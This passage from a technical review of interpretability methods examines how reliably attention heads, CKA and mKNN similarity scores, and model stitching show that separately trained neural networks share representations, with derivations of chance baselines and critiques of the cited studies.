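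| Prompt length | Head that attends evenly to all tokens so far, compared with one that attends only to the first | Head that attends to the previous token, compared with one that attends only to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 tokens | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 50 tokens | 0.30 | 0.04 |

These heads do the same thing at every prompt length, yet their similarity falls by more than half as prompts get longer. The measure itself could therefore cause part of the drop in stability.

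The differences in stability between layers have a similar problem. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single network and found that heads in the same layer resemble one another most in early and late layers, where stability is also highest. If all the heads in a layer attend in much the same way, any of them will match any head in that layer of a retrained network, so a stability of 1.0 would not show that each head has its own counterpart.

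The effect of AdamW could have the same cause. Smaller query weights tend to make a head spread its attention more evenly, and evenly spread attention patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do. That would raise stability under AdamW and explain the correlation with query weights. This is only a possibility, but the published scores cannot rule it out.

A baseline like the one for universal neurons would help. For each head, an analyst could take the similarity to its best match and subtract its average similarity to all the heads in the corresponding layer of the refit. Scores from untrained networks would also help, because attention in an untrained transformer is usually spread fairly evenly, so its heads might well get high scores before training.

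Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but this comparison is also hard to interpret because it uses two different measures. They scored the heads by cosine similarity and the residual stream by CKA, which measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. A CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7. A fair comparison would apply the same measure to the residual stream and to the heads' outputs, with a baseline for each.

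The study's most worrying claim is that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers, which would make the parts researchers most want to understand the hardest to find again. Bali and colleagues measured each head's importance by disabling it and checking how much worse the model predicted text. They then correlated importance with stability within each layer. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, but they call them "small and somewhat noisy", and each uses only 8 to 16 heads. Their summary for lay readers limits the claim to some deeper layers, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

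### When heads develop and where

Heads can be matched by more than their attention patterns. Trott describes five axes of correspondence, an idea taken from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by their function, connections and development even though no two brains are identical. The study of previous-token heads in the retrained Pythia models covered two of the five.

| Axis | Two heads correspond if they | Result for previous-token heads |
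|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job in the model | not tested |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | very similar across seeds |
| Positional | lie at a similar absolute or relative depth | varies across seeds |
| Relational | interact with other components in similar ways | not tested |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of weight or activation space | not tested |

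Position here means the layer, not the head's arbitrary number within it.

For each head, Trott measured the average attention from a token to the one before it,

R_h = 1/(n−1) · Σ_(i=2…n) A_h(i, i−1),

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A_h(i, i−1) is the weight that head h gives from token i to token i−1. Trott followed the highest value in each model through training. These curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher values.

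The correlations are less impressive than they look, because most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, before these heads appear. Any two curves that stay flat for that long and are high afterwards will correlate strongly, even if they differ in detail. The rise began at around step 1,000 in every model size, which is stronger evidence of agreement.

Even this may partly reflect the training schedule. All Pythia models train on the same number of tokens per step, and their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, increases until about step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this warm-up could affect the early changes they observed. Testing whether the heads depend on the schedule would require retraining with a different one, such as one with a longer warm-up.

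The finding that position varies is less secure. When Trott also measured the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one, the timing results were essentially the same, but the position results differed.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) shows how a mistaken description can survive a change of seed. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended more to the clarifying word as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. They reproduced their analysis of this development in all the available seeds of the model.

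In the original sentences, however, the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous word would have looked like a head for word meanings in every seed. Rivière and Trott checked for this by adding words between the two, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and by using verbs as clues. The heads in Pythia-14M performed poorly on the changed sentences, while several heads in Pythia-410M performed well. Disabling the heads in the smaller model still made it worse at distinguishing meanings, so they contribute to the task, but probably in a narrower way than the original sentences suggested. Testing new sentences in one model exposed this limit, which repeating the original test in more seeds could not have done.

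## Measures of representational similarity and their false positives

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron, or head by head, can miss agreement that only appears in a layer as a whole, so researchers also compare entire layers. They run the same inputs through both networks and score how similarly the two layers arrange them, usually from 0 to 1, without matching individual components. The score can be high even if the networks have learned nothing in common, because of the width of the layers, the test inputs, or the search for the best-matching pair of layers.

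### CKA and nearest neighbours

To calculate linear CKA, an analyst puts one network's activation vectors for n inputs into the rows of a matrix X, puts the other network's vectors for the same inputs into Y, and subtracts each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Each network has a table of dot products, one for every pair of inputs, which records how similar its vectors for those two inputs are. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

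mKNN uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) is the corresponding set in the second, then

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

| Change to one of the two representations | Effect on CKA | Effect on mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| rotate it, or multiply it by a constant | none | none |
| add the same vector to every activation vector | none | none, unless the analyst first scales all vectors to the same length |
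| stretch it in one direction | usually falls | none if every input keeps its neighbours |
| rearrange tight, well-separated clusters | usually falls | none |
| swap inputs around within tight clusters | almost none | falls |

Two networks with identical predictions can differ by any invertible linear map in their last layer. Neither measure ignores all such maps, so networks that behave identically can still get a low score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Without weight decay, none of 500 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA, even with unlimited training data, whereas pairs trained with weight decay and enough data reliably did.

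### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on such scores. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as networks see only images and captions produced by the world. The hypothesis combines a model-class claim, that capable networks become alike, with a task claim, that what they share reflects the world.

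They give three reasons to expect convergence. The contravariance principle applies to networks that have to solve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, such a network arrives at vectors f with

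f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and for captions. An image network and a text network then end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover this case.

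Their first experiment compared 78 vision models using mKNN. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than models that did badly. In the second, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether an image's neighbours were also its caption's neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with the vision models. In a further test, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores.

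The highest score between images and text was 0.16, out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues relied on mKNN because CKA had given only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind.

### Width and depth

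A score of 0.16 means little without the score that unrelated networks would get. For CKA this null baseline can be very high. Suppose that X and Y are pure noise, with n rows and d columns of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that n is large enough for the subtraction of means not to matter. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n products of independent numbers. Its expected square is n, so

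‖XᵀY‖² ≈ nd².

The matrix XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each close to n, which contribute dn² to the sum of squares. Its roughly d² other entries each have an expected square of n and contribute nd². Therefore

‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + nd² = nd(n + d),

and the same holds for Y. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, the CKA between two sets of independent noise is about 0.09 in 100 dimensions, 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 in 4,000 dimensions. Wider networks therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width also inflates the score when networks partly agree. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the networks get wider, CKA approaches 1 however weak the real relationship is.

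mKNN hardly has this problem. For unrelated representations, each input's k neighbours in one network are a random selection from the n − 1 other inputs, so on average k²/(n − 1) of them are also neighbours in the other network. The expected score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000, whatever the width. The 0.16 between images and text is therefore about sixteen times the chance level.

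Real activations are not independent noise, and most of their variance often lies in a few directions. Shi and colleagues give the chance level of CKA for any two sets of activations as

√(r_X · r_Y) / (n − 1),

where r is the effective dimension. It equals the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly over them, and it is smaller if the spread is uneven. A layer with 4,096 neurons whose variance lies evenly in 20 directions has a chance level of only 0.02 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.8 for noise of the same width. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem. There is also a debiased version of CKA with an expected chance score of zero.

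Depth adds a second source of false agreement. Because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks offer 1,024 pairs. If the chance scores of these pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The true effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. It also matters little when the comparison uses 1,024 inputs, because the standard deviation of a chance score for debiased CKA is then only about 0.0014. Differences in effective dimension between layers are a larger problem, because they make the maximum of ordinary CKA favour the layers with the highest chance level. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the two problems usually occur together.

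### Inputs that look alike

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or untrained. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this can distort CKA scores. They made two scrambled versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by adding random noise to every parameter, then compared their first layers on 20 small photographs. The CKA score was 0.99. The intact network and a copy trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although they had far more in common.

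To correct for this, Cui and colleagues also calculate a table K₀ of dot products between the raw inputs. They subtract from each network's table K the part that K₀ predicts:

dK = K − αK₀, with α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. After removing negative eigenvalues, so that what remains is again a valid table of dot products, they calculate CKA on the two remainders. The scrambled networks then scored 0.43 and the related ones 0.72, which is at least the right order.

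Width may have contributed to the original 0.99. With 20 images, an effective dimension of 5 is enough for a chance level of 0.26.

In a larger test, they compared 50 networks trained on the small photographs with one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and used random networks as the baseline. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA scored all 50 pairs significantly higher than the baseline. Ordinary CKA did so for none or 28% of the pairs, depending on the type of random network. From the fifth block on, even corrected CKA scored at most 4% of the pairs significantly higher than the baseline. The networks may differ in those later blocks, or the measure may not be sensitive enough to detect what they share.

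The correction can also remove real agreement. If two trained networks both preserve some of the similarity between raw inputs because it is useful for the task, subtracting K₀ discards that agreement. The correction can still remove too little, because it covers only the part of the similarity that depends linearly on pixels.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with a permutation test that works for any similarity measure:

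1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers. The vector for a photograph of a lighthouse might now be paired with the vector for a caption about a football club. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for instance 200.
4. Sort the 201 scores, including T, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ, so that at most 5% of the scores lie above it.
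5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below the threshold.

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2, and leaves a perfect score at 1. Shuffling destroys only the pairing of inputs and preserves the width, the effective dimension and the number of layers. The test has to include the search for the best pair of layers, because in simulations with pure noise, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced scores that rose with depth.

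Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 of the captioned Wikipedia images. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, which holds that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

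A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. The result is also less evidence against the original hypothesis than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues based their case on mKNN, for which the trend held.

Shuffling tests the hypothesis that the two representations are unrelated, but two networks that process the same images nearly always have related representations. In the case of the two scrambled networks with a CKA of 0.99, shuffling the images for one network destroys the match between similar photographs and similar activations, so the shuffled scores are much lower. If the threshold were 0.3, the calibrated score would still be (0.99 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 0.99. Calibration therefore does not correct for similarity between the inputs. mKNN has the same weakness, because two nearly identical photographs are likely to remain neighbours in almost any network.

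Images and captions share no pixels, but a milder form of the problem remains. Photographs of football matches have similar colours, and their captions share words. A crude representation based on colours and another based on word counts might therefore agree on some neighbours, even though neither captures what football is.

### Structure, distance and scale

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure, based on which inputs are near each other, with global measures that depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that these measures differ in two ways at once, in scale and in whether they depend on distances. It therefore uses a global measure that doesn't compare distances. This measure takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that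 two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size, as mKNN did.

They then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how well the two models agree on its length:

w = exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ),

with lengths measured relative to the typical large distance in each model. (This τ sets the strictness and is not a threshold.) At τ = 1, the scores kept about 85% of their unweighted value. At τ = 0.01, they kept about 6%, and the growth with model size had weakened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on structure, both locally and globally, much more than on distances.

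The 6% is less dramatic than it sounds, because at that setting a 5% difference in length cuts the weight to below 1%. The scores at τ = 1 correspond to a typical mismatch of very roughly 15%. Whether that is a large disagreement depends on how much the distances vary.

The evidence for global structure is also weaker than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so the overlap between trees mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance for nearly all pairs of models, but this agreement had no established trend with model size.

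Shi and colleagues also dispute that global convergence disappears. When the maximum over layers goes into the permutation test, the threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that matches best. Suppose the best pair scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.05, and another pair has a chance level of 0.30. Calibrating the maximum gives (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.14. Measured against its own chance level, the best pair would get 0.37. If the highest chance level grows quickly with model size, calibration can hide a real trend or reverse it. They tested this by correlating CKA with size within four families of language models:

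| Language models | Correlation of CKA with size, raw | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With debiased CKA, calibration changed the correlations by at most 0.06. The trend in calibrated CKA also had the same direction in all four families when the researchers fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of the network.

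This is good evidence that the loss of the trend depends on the procedure, but it does not establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any correlation to be statistically significant. The trends can also change sign with a routine preprocessing choice, which makes them weak support for either hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for BLOOMZ and compared middle layers, the correlation with size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

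The size of the test set also affects the score. Among 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but they may not be very similar to it. In a small collection, the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a large one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) kept the 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable only if k grew in proportion to the collection. The paper concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them, and that the "local" agreement found after calibration is coarse.

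Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale, an explanation that is hard to distinguish from Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. Their own measurements show that the drop is not inevitable, since each doubling of the test set lowered mKNN by about a third for pairs of a vision model and a language model and by about 14% for pairs of vision models, but by less than 1% for refits of Pythia-410M. Chance agreement halves with each doubling. Refits thus agree on fine distinctions where models of different kinds do not, and a single score on 1,024 inputs would not show how large that difference is.

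### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues suggest a reason why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, each input has a small set of attributes, such as "dog", "outdoors" and "snow", and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are properties of the input, so they are the same for every network, but the directions and weights depend on the network. Two inputs that share many attributes will then be close together in any good network, though the exact distance will vary between networks.

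Sparse codes from SAEs trained on various models often agreed more across models than the original activations did. Subtracting each model's average activation also consistently raised agreement. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if rare words leave more noise in the representation.

These results fit the account but do not establish that the models have the same features. The comparison still uses tables of similarities, now between sparse codes, so it can give a high score without matching individual latents across models.

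Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that width inflates CKA in real networks as it does for random matrices, because real activations are highly structured. The formula of Shi and colleagues partly settles this, because it holds for structured activations too. The inflation is therefore real, but its size depends on the effective dimension, and structure can make that much smaller than the width.

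Shi and colleagues tested another possible explanation for the disagreement, that models agree on the order of all distances but stretch the scale differently. They proved that two training objectives can have this effect in an idealised setting. For real pairs of vision and language models, however, allowing any such stretching explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a linear rescaling did. These models therefore disagree about which inputs are further apart, not just about the scale.

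### Translating without paired data

Another line of evidence comes from matching representations without a similarity score. If two representations have the same shape, it should be possible to rotate one onto the other without knowing which points correspond. The strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that such translation is possible. *Representing Beauty* (2025), a paper on aesthetics, describes the first demonstration, in which Jha and colleagues translated between the embedding spaces of separate models without paired examples. It interprets the result as evidence that the models share more than neighbourhoods.

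Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied the idea to brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. For each person, they trained a separate encoder that turns brain activity into vectors, with repeated viewings of the same photograph as the only training signal. To translate between two people, they grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched the clusters by how similar they were to one another. They used these matches to estimate a rough rotation, then refined it by repeatedly pairing each rotated vector with its nearest neighbours in the other person's space. The photographs in this step were different for each person.

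They tested the rotations on 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. On average, the closest vector in the second person's space belonged to the correct photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Rotations fitted to correctly paired photographs reached 88%.

A translation that works on new photographs is stronger evidence of shared geometry than a high CKA, because neither width nor a search over layers could produce it. But it doesn't require the geometries to be the same, since the correlation between two people's tables of distances averaged only 0.63.

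The photographs are also still a common cause, because everyone saw pictures from the same collection. If that collection contains many street scenes and few giraffes, any system that keeps similar pictures together will have a large cluster and a small one in corresponding places. Attempting the same translation between untrained networks would be a useful control. Koepke and colleagues add that demonstrations of unpaired matching between images and text come from restricted settings, such as collections with a hundred categories, and do not extend to realistic data.

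### What a high score leaves open for interpretability

Two language models may still use different circuits even if their CKA or mKNN score stays high after every correction, just as they may if their last layers match. The score also summarises the whole arrangement of inputs and doesn't identify any feature in it.

For the same reason, we cannot tell a real feature from a shortcut by a similarity score. All five pneumonia networks could group X-rays by the portable machine's mark, which would raise both CKA and mKNN, just as grouping them by signs of disease would.

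A feature can even be missing from one network without much effect on CKA. Suppose two layers share 20 equally strong, uncorrelated directions, and one layer has an additional feature with 1% as much variance as those 20 together. With plenty of inputs, CKA is

20 / √(20 × 20.04) ≈ 0.999,

where the 0.04 is the square of the feature's variance, 0.2. If that feature were the one that decides which surname to predict, an analyst who relied on the score would wrongly expect to find it in both networks. CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, which need not be the ones that matter for the behaviour under study.

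Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem from the philosophy of mind, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse seen in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". Many philosophers answer that what a state represents depends on its function, which includes how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment between models cannot show what the models represent, and that researchers need to trace how later components use a state.

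CKA and mKNN compare activations without tracing how later layers use them or intervening on either network. Two layers can get a perfect score even if nothing downstream in either network uses the information they share. Activation patching can test whether later layers within one network use that information, and model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can work with the activations of another.

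## Model stitching: running one network on another's activations

Model stitching passes activations from the early layers of one network (the sender) through a small trained map and into the later layers of another (the receiver). If the combined network still does the task, the receiver can evidently use what the sender computed. Accuracy alone does not show that separately trained networks represent the same things, though early results made it look like strong evidence. Later experiments showed that a stitched network can be perfectly accurate even when the "sender" is clustered random noise.

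### How stitching works

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method to find out whether the differences between separately trained image networks are genuine or only apparent. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose layer i of the sender f and layer j of the receiver g. Write f_≤i for the sender up to and including layer i, and g_>j for the part of the receiver after layer j.
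2. Freeze all the weights of both networks.
3. Insert a map T between them, usually an affine one, T(h) = Wh + b.
4. Fit W and b on training inputs.
5. Run the stitched network, g_>j(T(f_≤i(x))), on test inputs and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

T applies the same W and b at every image position in a convolutional network and at every token in a transformer.

The map has to be simple. If the sender's early layers keep all the information in the input, a complex enough map could reconstruct the input and then repeat whatever the receiver's early layers do. It would succeed no matter what the sender had learned.

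There are two main ways to fit the map. Task loss matching trains it to produce the correct outputs y, by minimising the average of

L( g_>j(T(f_≤i(x))), y ),

where L is an ordinary training loss. (Some researchers use the receiver's own output probabilities in place of y.) Direct matching doesn't use the labels. It asks the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same input, by minimising the average of

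‖ T(f_≤i(x)) − g_≤j(x) ‖.

With squared distances this is linear regression, so the best map can be calculated directly.

In the Okafor case, the team could cut the first model just after its previous-token head and the second just before its induction head. At the word "Okafor", the first model's activations then encode that the previous word was "Ada". If the stitched model still completes the second "Ada" with "Okafor", the map has presumably put this information into a form that the second model's induction head can use. A high CKA would not be evidence that the induction head can use the information.

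### The case for shared representations

Lenc and Vedaldi called their hybrids "Franken-CNNs". *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that these were nearly as accurate as the original networks in many cases. When the networks were joined at an early layer, this could happen even if the sender had been trained on a different task.

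Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to decide between two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internals that are incompatible with those of all other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel. The researchers measured the stitching penalty, the stitched network's test error minus the receiver's.

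Across six architectures, the penalty for pairs of refits trained on CIFAR-10 was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. It was also small for networks trained on separate halves of the data. On ImageNet, the penalty for stitching networks trained without labels into a network trained with them was up to 5 points. In a smaller version of this comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Even a network that had only learned to tell animals from objects could supply the first half of the layers for a network that recognises all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

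When the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images replaced those of a network trained on 10,000, the combined network was more accurate than the receiver alone. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that more data produces a better version of the same representation rather than a different one.

The same study also tested untrained sending networks. The stitching penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitching map could not have been doing the classification by itself.

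Csiszárik and colleagues reached similar conclusions using retrained copies of three convolutional architectures. In a ResNet-20, training the stitching map on the task loss almost fully preserved accuracy at most layers, and the worst result, after the first layer, was still 80% of the original accuracy. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with hardly any drop in accuracy, so one network may be able to use another's activations even when the CKA between them is only moderate.

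These results are strong evidence against the snowflakes scenario, because no affine map should have connected the networks if their internals had been completely incompatible. Bansal and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that the representations of refits are essentially equivalent. The results support that claim only if stitching fails when representations differ in important ways.

### Distant layers and unfamiliar activations

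In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, trying every combination of layers instead of only corresponding ones. Each sender layer fitted every receiver layer at the same or a smaller relative depth, not just the one or two nearby layers they had expected. Activations from near the end of the sender could replace those near the start of the receiver, which then applied most of its processing to an image that the sender had already processed. Stitching from early layers into much later ones failed.

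They considered two explanations. Networks might gradually discard everything about the image except its class, in which case the map only needs to pass on the class. Or the map might be "hacking" the receiver by producing activations that the receiver would never compute but that happen to lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the map's output was from the receiver's normal activations. The distance was usually larger after task loss matching than after direct matching, but by less than they had predicted, so they left the question open.

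Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence of hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10 and applied a test that any measure of similarity should pass. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between refits, each layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position. The table gives the share of layers that each measure matched correctly. Chance is one in eight for the ResNets, which have eight blocks of layers, and one in twelve for the ViTs.

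| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT, same network | ResNet-18, between refits | ViT, between refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

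The first two columns were an easy test for task loss matching, because the best map from a layer to itself changes nothing, and the researchers started training from that map. Even so, some other layer often scored higher. Many of the scores were nearly equal, so small random differences in training may have decided which layer came first. If so, the problem is more that the measure can't tell the layers apart than that it ranks them wrongly.

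To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer of the receiver to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. After task loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the map's output from normal activations completely, even though the stitched networks were very accurate. In some cases this happened when the sender and receiver layers were the same, so training had moved the map away from a perfect solution. After direct matching, high accuracy came with normal-looking activations. The study covers only image classifiers, but it is good evidence that an affine map can achieve high accuracy by giving the receiver activations it doesn't normally produce.

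A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the two layers may differ or the map may have been trained poorly. Balogh and Jelasity regard failure as evidence that the layers differ, since even a map free to exploit the receiver could not connect them. But Csiszárik and colleagues found that maps trained from random starting values sometimes got stuck at low accuracy, while maps that started from the direct matching solution consistently did well.

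### Stitching colours and noise into a digit classifier

Networks that rely on entirely different cues can also be stitched together. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this using handwritten digits from MNIST, to which they added coloured backgrounds. In their main dataset, each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. They trained one network to classify images by colour, with the digits randomised, and another to classify them by digit, with the colours randomised.

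They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using the dataset in which both cues matched. At every layer, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual criterion, the two networks have compatible representations, even though one learned to use colour and the other learned to use shape.

The colour network might still pass on some information about shape, even though it had no use for it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They also fitted and tested the map on the patches, so the inputs contained no shape information. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits.

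They also ran the experiment without a sender. For each of the ten classes, they chose a random vector, made 6,000 noisy copies of it, and treated these as a sender's activations. The digit classifier sorted them into the right classes as well as it sorted digits. An ImageNet classifier sorted clusters of noise with 96.6% to 100% accuracy at its later layers, but with less than 5% at its first two stitching points. The researchers suspect that longer training would have helped there. They also stitched a network trained on photographs to the last layer of one trained on pictures of birdsong. The combination classified ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task.

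In the experiments with colour patches, noise and birdsong, unlike in ordinary stitching, the researchers scored the stitched network on the sender's classes. A score of 100% therefore means that it told ten colours apart, not that it recognised digits. Researchers would not normally compare two networks this way. The experiment with matching colours and digits followed the normal procedure, but it could not rule out leaked shape information. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that stitching accuracy can be high without any shared cue.

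### Why separable classes are enough

Suppose the sender puts red patches near the point (0, 0), green ones near (1, 0) and blue ones near (0, 1). Suppose also that the receiver classifies activations near (2, 5) as the digit 0, near (4, 1) as 1 and near (7, 7) as 2. Then the affine map

T(u, v) = (2, 5) + u·(2, −4) + v·(5, 2)

sends red to 0, green to 1 and blue to 2. It would be just as easy to find a map that sends red to 1, green to 2 and blue to 0. Smith and colleagues did something similar with real networks. They stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on, and reached the network's normal accuracy at the later layers.

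An affine map on d dimensions can send d + 1 points to any chosen positions, provided that the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Ten classes therefore need only nine dimensions, and the layers of a ResNet-18 have 64 to 512 channels. If the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, the map only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class, regardless of what the sender used to form the clusters. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise to the random clusters and made them overlap.

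This also explains most of the earlier results. An untrained sender fails because its activations don't separate the classes. Late layers fit into early ones because late layers separate the classes best. Bansal and colleagues' control with untrained networks ruled out a map powerful enough to learn the task, but not one that merely moves clusters.

The argument also weakens the conclusion that a sender is better than the receiver if stitching it in raises accuracy. Smith and colleagues exceeded the receiver's accuracy when they stitched the colour network into the digit network, the digit network into the colour network at some layers, and the digit network into itself. Two networks can't each be better than the other, and a network can't be better than itself, so part of the gain must come from the map. A generally helpful map would not explain why Bansal and colleagues found that a wide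 network improved a narrow one but the narrow one did not improve the wide one.

The X-ray networks have only two labels, so the map would need to separate only two clusters. A network that detects the portable machine's mark and one that detects signs of pneumonia could be stitched with little loss on the hospital's archive, because they mostly give the same answers on those images.

### Stricter tests and what they miss

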